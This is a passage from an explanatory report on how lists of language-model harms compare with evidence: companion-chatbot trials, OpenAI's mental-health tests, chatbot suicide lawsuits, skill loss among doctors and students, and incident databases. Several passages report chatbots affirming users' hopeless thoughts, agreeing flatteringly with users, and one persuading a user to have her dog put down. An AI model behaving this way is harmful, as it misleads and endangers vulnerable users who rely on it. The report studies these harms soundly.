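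This result is less alarming than it sounds, because participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, and someone who became lonelier during the month might have talked to it more for that reason. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers could compare different ways of using it but not using it with not using it. The voices seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence at first, compared with text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

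*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports larger trials, with 3,532 people, that varied how strongly a model encouraged a relationship with the user. Models that did so moderately produced the most attachment, and a month of heavy use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

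These trials suggest that a chatbot's design can affect attachment, and that a few weeks of moderate use does the average person little harm or good. They are much too small to rule out the harms the lawsuits describe. At OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania, and a group of 3,532 would include two or three. Neither group is large enough to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000, which would still affect 80,000 of 800 million people.

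The companies' records could help here. When OpenAI released and then withdrew the April 2025 update, it changed the behaviour of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users within days. Comparing signs of crisis before, during and after that period would come much closer to measuring an effect than a single week's percentage does. But because most people had the update for only a few days, the comparison would capture quick reactions better than slow attachment.

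### New tests and what they measure

In the same October 2025 post, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. Its guides, which it also calls taxonomies, describe the relevant conversations and the replies it wants. The emotional reliance guide distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The guides do more than list risks, because OpenAI trains its models on them and scores replies against them.

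OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which predates this training. That version scored 0.874 out of 1 on messages showing intent to self-harm, which OpenAI had long tested, but only 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, two new categories. The tests may differ in difficulty, but this is the pattern one would expect if a company's models do well mainly on what the company measures. By October, the scores for emotional reliance and mental health had risen to 0.976 and 0.926.

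OpenAI checked the improvement in three ways. The first column below is derived from the scores it published for its automated tests, and the other two are its own estimates.

| Area | Fall in unwanted replies, automated tests | Fall in real use | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | about 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | about 61% | 65% | 52% |
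| Emotional reliance | about 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every area. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI had already described that version as better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so a comparison with the older model should have shown a larger improvement. Pairs of clinicians only agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model towards the same definitions its automated tests use.

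All three columns are about replies. None measures whether users became less attached, saw more of their friends or recovered sooner, so in DeepMind's later terms this is mostly testing at the capability layer.

Other lists have since become more specific too. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar's article in Homeland Security Newswire, names "unhealthy dependence" as a threat to autonomy. MIT's tracker of AI incidents has a psychological category (see a later section).

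### Whether a better list would have helped

A more specific entry in 2021 might have changed how people tested. It could have read, "After months of daily conversation, a user withdraws from family, and the chatbot agrees with the user's most hopeless thoughts." That entry would have given evaluators a reason to simulate long conversations and look at how a person's messages change over time. The actual entries would have led them to check whether the chatbot claims to be human or a qualified therapist, and whether it mentions a helpline.

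But the more precise names from 2024 did not lead to a release test for more than a year. The Raine complaint also suggests that OpenAI could detect the danger but had no procedure for getting a person to act on it. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI's software flagged the danger hundreds of times. Matthew Raine told the Senate that the company did not call parents or the authorities.

Acting on flags is hard at this scale. If OpenAI's staff spent 20 minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the work would take 400,000 hours a week, or 10,000 full-time employees. Many of the flags would be false alarms, and calling the police or an abusive parent can itself do harm. Closer monitoring also means that the company reads more of what people confide in it, the danger Weidinger and colleagues described in their entry on exploited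 trust. A stricter threshold would reduce all of these problems. In Adam Raine's case, only 6% of the flagged messages scored above 90%, but 23 such messages from one teenager would have been a strong reason for somebody to look.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its new tests. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies, until he began discussing philosophy with it that January. They say he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and they allege that OpenAI alerted nobody. No court has yet examined these claims. The new tests would score the chatbot's reply to such a question, but they would not alert his parents that he had asked it.

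## Lost skills and uniform thinking: effects that build up slowly

Some possible effects of language models build up slowly, unlike the serious harms in the chatbot lawsuits, which happened on known dates. A doctor may gradually get worse at finding tumours without software, or a million people may come to write in much the same way. Harm taxonomies were late to include most of these effects.

### When the lists began to name them

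DeepMind's 2021 list came closest to covering these slow effects in its area on misinformation. The summary warns of "less well-informed users" and "eroding trust in shared information". Weidinger and colleagues thought false answers would mislead individuals and, at scale, could increase distrust and undermine democratic decisions. They also described a subtler problem, in which a model presents a majority opinion as fact.

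The paper also has a paragraph on "homogenising effects", but these are not listed separately among the 21 risks. The paragraph is in the entry on exclusionary norms, which covers models that, for example, define a family as a married man and woman with children. The paragraph suggests that wide use of language models could lead to "increasingly homogenous discourse". People might also adopt a model's categories in their own writing, which would then become training data for later models.

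Skill loss is almost absent from the taxonomy. The entry on jobs mentions workers who might end up checking a model's output for errors, with little chance to develop their skills. The entry on fraud mentions people who use a model to cheat in an exam, but it classes this as deception and leaves out what they fail to learn.

Later lists made these effects easier to find. NIST's 2024 profile put "homogenization" in the name of its entry on bias. MIT's classification has a subdomain that includes "loss of consensus reality", which roughly means people no longer agree on basic facts. La Malfa's team has a category for the erosion of workers' abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses critical thinking and memory under risks to human autonomy, separately from false information.

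### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence that professionals can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for polyps in the bowel and software can mark suspected ones on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

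According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports this as a 6% drop, but it is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate.

The true drop could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was not randomised, so the season or a change in the patients may explain some of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

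A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
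| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. An odds ratio of 1 means no change in the odds of finding a growth. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (plausible range 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegians is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss, such as an odds ratio of 0.85, would fit both, although the studies counted different growths.

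The result for the less experienced Norwegians is harder to interpret. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage may improve with practice, so an unchanged rate could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have helped to solve it. AI may also help beginners in the long run. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with the software improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

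One possible mechanism is that doctors get less practice at searching. An earlier study found that their eyes travel less when the software is on.

### Practice with and without a chatbot

Students may fail to acquire a skill in the first place, rather than lose one they had. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without help. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems.

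People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. The chatbot users also skipped more problems (20% against 11%), although a wrong answer carried no penalty. The researchers had given GPT-5 the correct solution to every practice problem, so false information can't explain the result. A more accurate model, the obvious remedy for the "less well-informed users" described in 2021, would have made no difference.

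The first trial probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a test that weak participants could pass by asking the chatbot. The second trial selected people with a test they took before the chatbot was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the chatbot group solved 76% of the final problems and the other group solved 89%.

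In the second trial, results varied with how people used the chatbot. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who reported not using it solved 89%. But participants chose how to use it, and the non-users did much better than the control group, which had no chatbot either. Some of these differences therefore probably reflect existing differences between the people who chose each use. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Those who asked for help may have done so because they found the puzzles hard.

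Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, collects further trials, with results in both directions.

| Participants | Help from AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school maths students | Unrestricted GPT-4 | Exam scores 17% lower |
| The same trial, another group | GPT-4 set up to give hints | No detectable difference |
| 64 software engineers learning a new code library | Free use of AI | Quiz scores 17% lower |
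| 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
| 211 students | Free use of an assistant | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 adults practising empathic communication | AI evaluated and guided their attempts | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

The maths trial is especially informative because the researchers assigned the versions at random. During practice, scores rose by 48% with unrestricted GPT-4 and by 127% with the version that gave hints. A teacher who saw only these scores would have thought both versions were working.

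Fan suggests that the outcome depends on how much of the mental work the learner still does. Recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. This explanation fits the results well, but no trial in the collection randomly varied how much mental work students did, and a student can read hints as passively as answers.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons people also give up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slower and harder. People who rarely struggle through a problem may also never find out that they could have solved it. The trials did not test either idea, and they measured performance only minutes after the chatbot was taken away.

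### Ten years of maths problems

To look for effects over years, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an online maths program with more than four million students a year. They compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and moving things on the screen. Their method amounts to this calculation:

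effect = change in word problems − change in graph problems

Comparing the time students spend on word problems with the time they spend on graph problems cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as a weaker year of students. The researchers made this comparison in 3.2 million records of study time from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, which adds up to about 27% over 11 quarters. The relative fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade, where children presumably had less access to chatbots.

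In supervised placement tests, students did not get faster at word problems and seem to have remembered less, which suggests that they had not simply become more efficient. In 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of answers had been right before (an invented figure), about 64% would be right afterwards. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without outside help.

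This is probably the best evidence so far of an effect outside experiments. It is indirect, because the researchers could not see who used a chatbot. The estimate is also imprecise, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that sells ALEKS. Chatbots have also become better at reading images, so students may have started to get help with graph problems too, which would make the estimate too low.

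### Less effort or less ability

Much of the research on AI and critical thinking measures effort or asks people to describe their own habits, but people can put less effort into a task without becoming worse at it. In a 2025 survey, knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on behaviour related to critical thinking. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who think less critically may use AI more.

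A small MIT study, also from 2025, recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with an AI assistant. Its title refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of evidence limited by a small sample. Recordings made during a task can show how people are working at that moment, but an accumulated debt would have to appear later, when they write without help. Testing for that convincingly would need many more people.

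Fan reports that in a trial with 117 students, ChatGPT improved the students' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned, which the essay grades alone would not have shown. Fan also reports that the students monitored their own work less while using ChatGPT.

Making less effort can do harm immediately, even if no skill is lost. In an experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It could also make gradual skill loss more dangerous, because somebody who can no longer do a task well is less likely to notice the software's mistakes.

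### Better individually, more alike together

In 2024 Doshi and Hauser reported that generative AI made individual people's short stories more creative but reduced the variety of the stories as a group. The two results are compatible. Suppose ten employees each propose a solution to the same problem. Working alone, they come up with ten different ideas, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is:

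1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

Now they all consult the same chatbot. Each employee's idea has a 30% chance of success, but there are only two different ideas among the ten people:

1 − 0.7² = 51%

Each employee's proposal is better, but the company is much more likely to end up with no successful idea. It would need at least seven different ideas of the new quality to beat the original 89% chance of at least one success. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently. The loss of variety does little harm where one good answer is enough and everyone can use it, as with the correct dose of a medicine.

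The sameness comes partly from how a model chooses its words. If 60% of the texts it learned from describe a family in one way and 40% in another, a model that always picks the most likely continuation will give the first description every time. Weidinger and colleagues identified this as a possible cause of exclusionary norms. Adding some randomness to the choice helps, but people who ask the same model similar questions may still get similar answers.

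Training new models on the resulting text could make it worse. In a deliberately extreme example, half of all new text comes from that model and the other half keeps the old 60:40 mix, so the majority description makes up 80% of the new text. If people's own writing follows the new mix and the next model behaves the same way, the share rises to 90%. Developers can slow the process by keeping older human writing in the training data and filtering out generated text.

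Opinions may converge too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions they expressed, and those they held, towards the ones it suggested. Suppose two people hold positions of 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and a model moves each of them a fifth of the way towards 60. They end up at 28 and 76, so the distance between them falls from 60 points to 48.

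But many chatbots also tend to agree with the user, as the previous section described. A model that told each of these two people that they were right could leave them as far apart as before, or push them further apart. Chatbots could therefore make a population's opinions more uniform, which is the effect "homogenization" refers to, or more divided, depending on which tendency is stronger.

### Are these old fears?

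People have long worried about the mental effects of new tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. Similar worries followed calculators, search engines and satellite navigation. People who rely on such aids sometimes perform worse without them, but most of them rarely have to go without, and they can use the time saved for something else. A drop in unaided performance is therefore not automatically a harm.

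Schools adapted to earlier technologies by teaching more of what machines could not do. Fan argues that this may be harder now, because students also hand the more demanding work to chatbots. When Anthropic analysed 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot, creating made up 39.8% of what students delegated and analysing 30.2%. Liu and colleagues add that some skills a machine can replace are still necessary for learning others. A calculator can add fractions, but a pupil who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra.

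The comparison with calculators is more reassuring for some skills than for others. Losing the ability to do long division matters little if the calculator is reliable, but doctors still need to be able to find polyps themselves if the software misses some or is unavailable. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors did not find more polyps of 5 mm or larger with AI than without it, so for them even a small loss of skill might not have been offset by any benefit.

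### What would measure a slow effect

If the Polish result is right and AI caused the drop, doctors working without the software would find adenomas in 224 of every 1,000 patients instead of 284. The other 60 patients would not know that their adenomas had been missed, and each doctor already missed some growths before AI arrived. No one would have a specific event to report, so incident databases, the subject of the next section, are likely to miss this kind of harm.

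Companies' records of chatbot use don't solve the problem. They show what people ask for and what they get, but not what those people could do alone. Fan defines the missing quantity as:

change in skill = unaided performance later − unaided performance at the start

Fan proposes recruiting students who agree to share their chatbot conversations, and testing them without AI before they use the chatbot, soon after, and again after a delay. The tests should include unfamiliar problems, to check that students have learned more than one procedure. Where possible, researchers would also decide at random whether the chatbot gives answers, hints or comments on the student's own attempt. Because these records could be used to spy on students, Fan wants researchers, not the teachers who give the grades, to control them.

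Such a study has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.42, as in the reading trial, requires about 90 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 1,600 per group, and more if the students come from only a few schools. An effect of 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reached most of a generation or grew every year, but it is easy to dismiss, and experts in a survey described later ranked overreliance low in severity.

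Workplaces could use simpler methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its employees depend too heavily on AI. A group of hospitals could adopt AI software in random order and regularly record how well their doctors do without it. Hospitals still waiting for the software would serve as a comparison over the same months.

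Uniform thinking has to be measured differently, because testing one person can't reveal it. Researchers would have to compare sets of essays, ideas or opinions from groups that do and don't use AI, and repeat the comparison over several years. They should also record how good each piece of work is, since a group's work can become more varied just because it contains more mistakes.

Finding people for the comparison will become harder as AI use spreads. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the share of Americans who use general-purpose AI at work rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Those who still avoid it may differ from everyone else in age, occupation or attitude, and researchers can no longer get a baseline score from people who have used it for years. Rismanchian and colleagues could look back ten years only because ALEKS was recording students' work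 long before ChatGPT existed.

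## Lists compared with recorded incidents and users' reports

Many harms lead to a news story or a lawsuit, and volunteers and international organisations have collected thousands of such cases. Researchers can use these collections to check whether the harms that occurred fit the categories on existing lists (coverage), and whether the lists' authors paid most attention to the harms that appear most often (frequency). Both answers depend on how cases get into the collections, and some harms, such as a doctor's gradual loss of a skill, involve no event that anyone could report.

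### How a case becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database, the best-known collection, copies a practice from computer security, where a shared public catalogue gives each known software flaw its own number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that people submit news articles, legal allegations and other public documents, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. Near misses also count, so a self-driving car running a red light can be an incident even if it hits nobody.

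The OECD's monitor works automatically, using a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that report the same event (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that by 2026 the monitor had more than 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database about 1,600. Both draw heavily on the news, so most of the difference probably comes from their methods.

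It is often hard to decide where one incident ends and another begins. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of fraud over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The database has one entry for this and one for an offensive translation that Facebook produced for the Thai king's birthday ceremony. Language models make the problem worse, because even a rare error can affect thousands of users in almost the same way. The editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

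Some entries have no clear victim. In one, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but find them among the hardest to compare with other entries. They also point out that nobody may ever know whether a harm would have happened without the AI system.

Volunteers and researchers label the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its *List of taxonomies* has three schemes: one for types of harm, one for technical causes, and MIT's classification of risks. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", which is useful when the only evidence is a newspaper story. By 2024 they had applied the harm scheme to 214 of more than 750 incidents and the cause scheme to 188.

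### What the databases miss

Developers often know much more about a failure than journalists do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while companies can keep detailed records of their own incidents private. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that both developers and users underreport incidents.

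Journalists also prefer to cover some harms over others. A deepfake of a celebrity makes a good story, but an employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work has reason to keep quiet about it. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) therefore uses the AI Incident Database to confirm particular cases but not to estimate how many there are. Police figures are also incomplete, because many fraud victims never complain to the FBI, and its earlier reports included voice-cloning fraud under business email fraud and did not count it separately.

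### 499 incidents and one new harm

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared recorded incidents with existing lists. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC's repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers coded a tenth of these as training, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every contributing failure.

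Where a report didn't show whether anyone had suffered harm, the researchers assumed that someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down. They coded this as if the decision had been wrong, although nobody knew whether it was. Some of the harms they recorded may therefore never have occurred.

They found 41 kinds of harm, and only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the lists they had reviewed. Several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission pages. Earlier lists had included the risk that AI would devalue human creativity over the years, but not the risk that it would overwhelm editors with submissions within months.

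The study's method favoured this apparently excellent coverage. Li and colleagues began with a combined list of categories from Weidinger's 2023 paper and Abercrombie's taxonomy, and coders who already have a category that roughly fits are less likely to invent another. Abercrombie's group had also tested its categories on entries from AIAAIC's repository, which supplied some of the 499 incidents, so the study partly tested the list on the kind of cases that had helped to shape it. The total of 41 also leaves out any harm on the starting list that matched no incident, so readers can't tell from it how many predicted harms failed to appear.

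The study is more informative about causes. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40% of the total. The next most common causes were problematic collection or use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80), and hallucination, in which a model presents false claims as fact (56). Some harms required two failures. For example, fake court cases ended up in legal filings because a model invented them and a person failed to check them, so preventing either failure would have prevented the harm.

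Most of the victims had not used the system that harmed them. Deepfakes largely explain this, because the person shown in a fake pornographic picture or the company tricked into paying a fake executive did not choose to use AI. Harms to autonomy, a category that includes impersonation, were the most common kind, and all but one affected non-users. Testing a model's accuracy would do little to protect these victims, because the image generator or voice cloner may be working as intended.

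Only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that produce text. Malicious use was the most common failure for every other type of output, while hallucination was prominent for text. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to language models alone.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024), as Li and colleagues describe it, found almost the opposite about victims and malice. It used language models to classify 639 AI incident reports by what the harm was, where it arose and who suffered it. In the vast majority of cases, the victim was the person dealing directly with the system, and most harms involved no malice. In both studies, harms to autonomy were the most common.

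Li's team attributes the difference to generative AI, because the earlier study covered all kinds of AI systems. That is plausible, since generative AI makes convincing impersonation much easier. But one study used language models to classify the cases and the other used people, which may also explain some of the difference.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much selection matters even among recent systems. They started with over 700 reported incidents and kept only cases in which a text-based system had harmed the organisation deploying it and much of the conversation was public. This produced 134 examples. Intentional abuse caused 15% of these cases, and the most common hazard was misinformation, at 33%. A telephone scam with a cloned voice could not have qualified, because there was no chatbot conversation and the victim was not the deployer.

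### What developers and researchers write about

Rao and colleagues also used Velázquez's method of classifying incidents to compare three sources. The first was model cards on the website Hugging Face, which are documents that developers publish alongside their models. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The remaining cards mentioned 37,401 risks, counting repeats. The second source was MIT's repository, which then held 967 risks, and the third was the 869 cases in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

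The table gives each domain's share of the entries in each source, in percent.

| MIT domain | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44 | about 40, together with the next row | 27 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37 | included above | 24 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
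| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6 | 7 | 2 |

Developers wrote mostly about what they could see while building and testing a model. The first two domains account for 81% of their mentions and 51% of the incidents, so these concerns were often justified. Researchers gave relatively more space to the last three domains, which make up 37% of the entries in MIT's repository but only 14% of the incidents. This is the basis for the finding that the topics researchers stress account for fewer than 15% of recorded cases.

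Malicious use and misinformation together make up 35% of the incidents, 23% of the researchers' entries and 14% of the developers' mentions. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups overlooked these harms because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Developers' warnings were also sometimes too vague to help. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't mention fraud, even though this hazard is behind many deepfake scams, including one that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars.

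The researchers' 14% is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems. Damage to jobs or the environment takes longer to appear and is harder to trace to one system, so newspapers seldom report it as an incident. Rao and colleagues therefore describe the attention to such harms as forward-looking. A harm's share of entries in MIT's repository also reflects how often authors wrote about it rather than how often it occurs.

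Differences in labelling may also explain part of the gap between researchers and incidents, because people sorted MIT's entries while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on MIT's entries, it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. It put 32 entries under malicious use that people had placed elsewhere. Those entries make up about 3% of the repository, compared with a gap of only five percentage points for malicious use, though errors in the other direction may cancel some of this out. The 18-point gap between incidents and developers is much too large to explain this way.

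The three sources don't cover the same technology either. Language models make up about 62% of the models on Hugging Face, but the recorded incidents include older and quite different systems, such as a warehouse robot that injured workers by puncturing a can of bear spray.

### A list built from Reddit posts

Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried to find out what a taxonomy would look like if it started from users' complaints. They published the result in October 2026. Their method had five main steps:

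1. They chose 1,000 Reddit forums where posts about AI harm were especially common, and collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026.
2. A Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, selected 575,000 posts that described harms from AI or concerns about them.
3. The model summarised each post and extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks".
4. It merged 1.6 million concepts into 43,000, then organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
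5. It assigned each post to all the categories that clearly fitted.

The computing cost about $3,500, so a company or regulator could afford to repeat the exercise every few months.

In the fourth step, the researchers gave Gemini no existing taxonomy to start from. Older lists may still have had some influence, because the codes for the summaries came partly from the categories in incident databases and Gemini's training text probably included published taxonomies. Even so, the search was more open than Li's.

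Two researchers then checked MIT's 24 subdomains against the new list, which fully covered 13 and partly covered eight. One of those eight includes both cyberattacks and weapons, but the Reddit list mentions only cyberattacks. The list missed three subdomains: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The dataset included posts about these subjects, but too few to form a category. Over 70% of all the posts described harm to the person writing, and people rarely experience the concentration of power as something a particular chatbot did to them.

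This comparison measures how much of MIT's list turns up on Reddit. The list's coverage depends on how many of the users' complaints would fit it, and for that the study gives examples but no overall count. Delivery drivers complain of unpredictable pay set by algorithms. Office workers describe managers who order them to use AI tools that can't yet do the job. MIT has one subdomain for breaches of privacy, while the Reddit list has four, including the leaking of business secrets and the use of people's data for training without their consent.

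### Grief for a discontinued companion

About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, expressed grief over an AI companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Changes at Character.AI produced smaller peaks. Some users wrote as if someone had died. Others objected to being called delusional and said they simply missed the old model's tone.

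Rowe and colleagues reviewed expert taxonomies and found no direct equivalent for users' posts about their distress when a product ended. Filing these posts under "overreliance" would suggest discouraging attachment in the first place, but the distress came from the way the product ended. The researchers recommend advance notice, a gradual shutdown and a way to save old conversations.

The category also shows that an attempt to prevent one harm can cause another, which is easy to miss when a list treats harms separately. Bereaved families call GPT-4o defective in their lawsuits. Removing it may have protected some users, but it clearly hurt others.

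### How reliable the Reddit list is

The researchers checked samples at each stage. In a sample of 50 posts the model selected, 35 concerned AI harm. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't concern AI harm, although later sorting may have removed some of them. In a sample of 50 rejected posts, the model had wrongly rejected one. At that rate, it would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts among the more than five million it rejected, but one error is too little evidence for a firm estimate.

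Two researchers agreed on 90% of these 100 posts. They found it harder to judge whether the model had put posts in the right categories, and agreed on only 72% of a sample of 60. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.31 by Cohen's kappa and 0.65 by Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement. They reported AC1 as well because kappa can be very low when nearly every answer is the same. After settling their differences, they judged 89% of the model's labels correct. This figure may be somewhat too high, because it is easier to agree with a label the model has already chosen than to choose the same one from scratch.

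Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers also chose forums where complaints were common, and they left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words. The largest category, with 45% of posts, was user frustration, which includes trouble with subscriptions and other minor annoyances. Many posts express fears about what AI might do, so counting those posts as harms would mix predictions with outcomes.

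Li's incidents, which come from incident databases, mostly involve harm to people other than the user, while the Reddit posts mostly describe harm to the person posting. Journalists are more likely to write about a deepfake scam than about somebody who misses a chatbot, but that person can post about it themselves.

### Rating how bad each case was

A count of incidents gives a rude translation the same weight as a death, so MIT's incident tracker adds a severity scale to the AI Incident Database. The scale is based on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which distinguishes tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The framework also separates harm that has occurred from harm that might occur later. Annotators who used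 it found intangible harm difficult to record because they often couldn't tell whether it had happened or only could have.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten types come from CSET's framework, and MIT's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates every type separately. MIT reports that the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as much as two individual experts agree with each other.

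One incident can therefore appear under several types. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could rate highly for both physical and psychological harm, and adding up the totals for each type would count it twice. A rating of "negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. An article about a fake video may describe who made it without mentioning whether anybody believed it, so a low rating for epistemic harm could reflect what the journalist left out.

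The new epistemic category is welcome, but it doesn't solve the problem of slow effects, because the tracker rates one incident at a time. MIT acknowledges that the tracker does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

### Why counts are not rates

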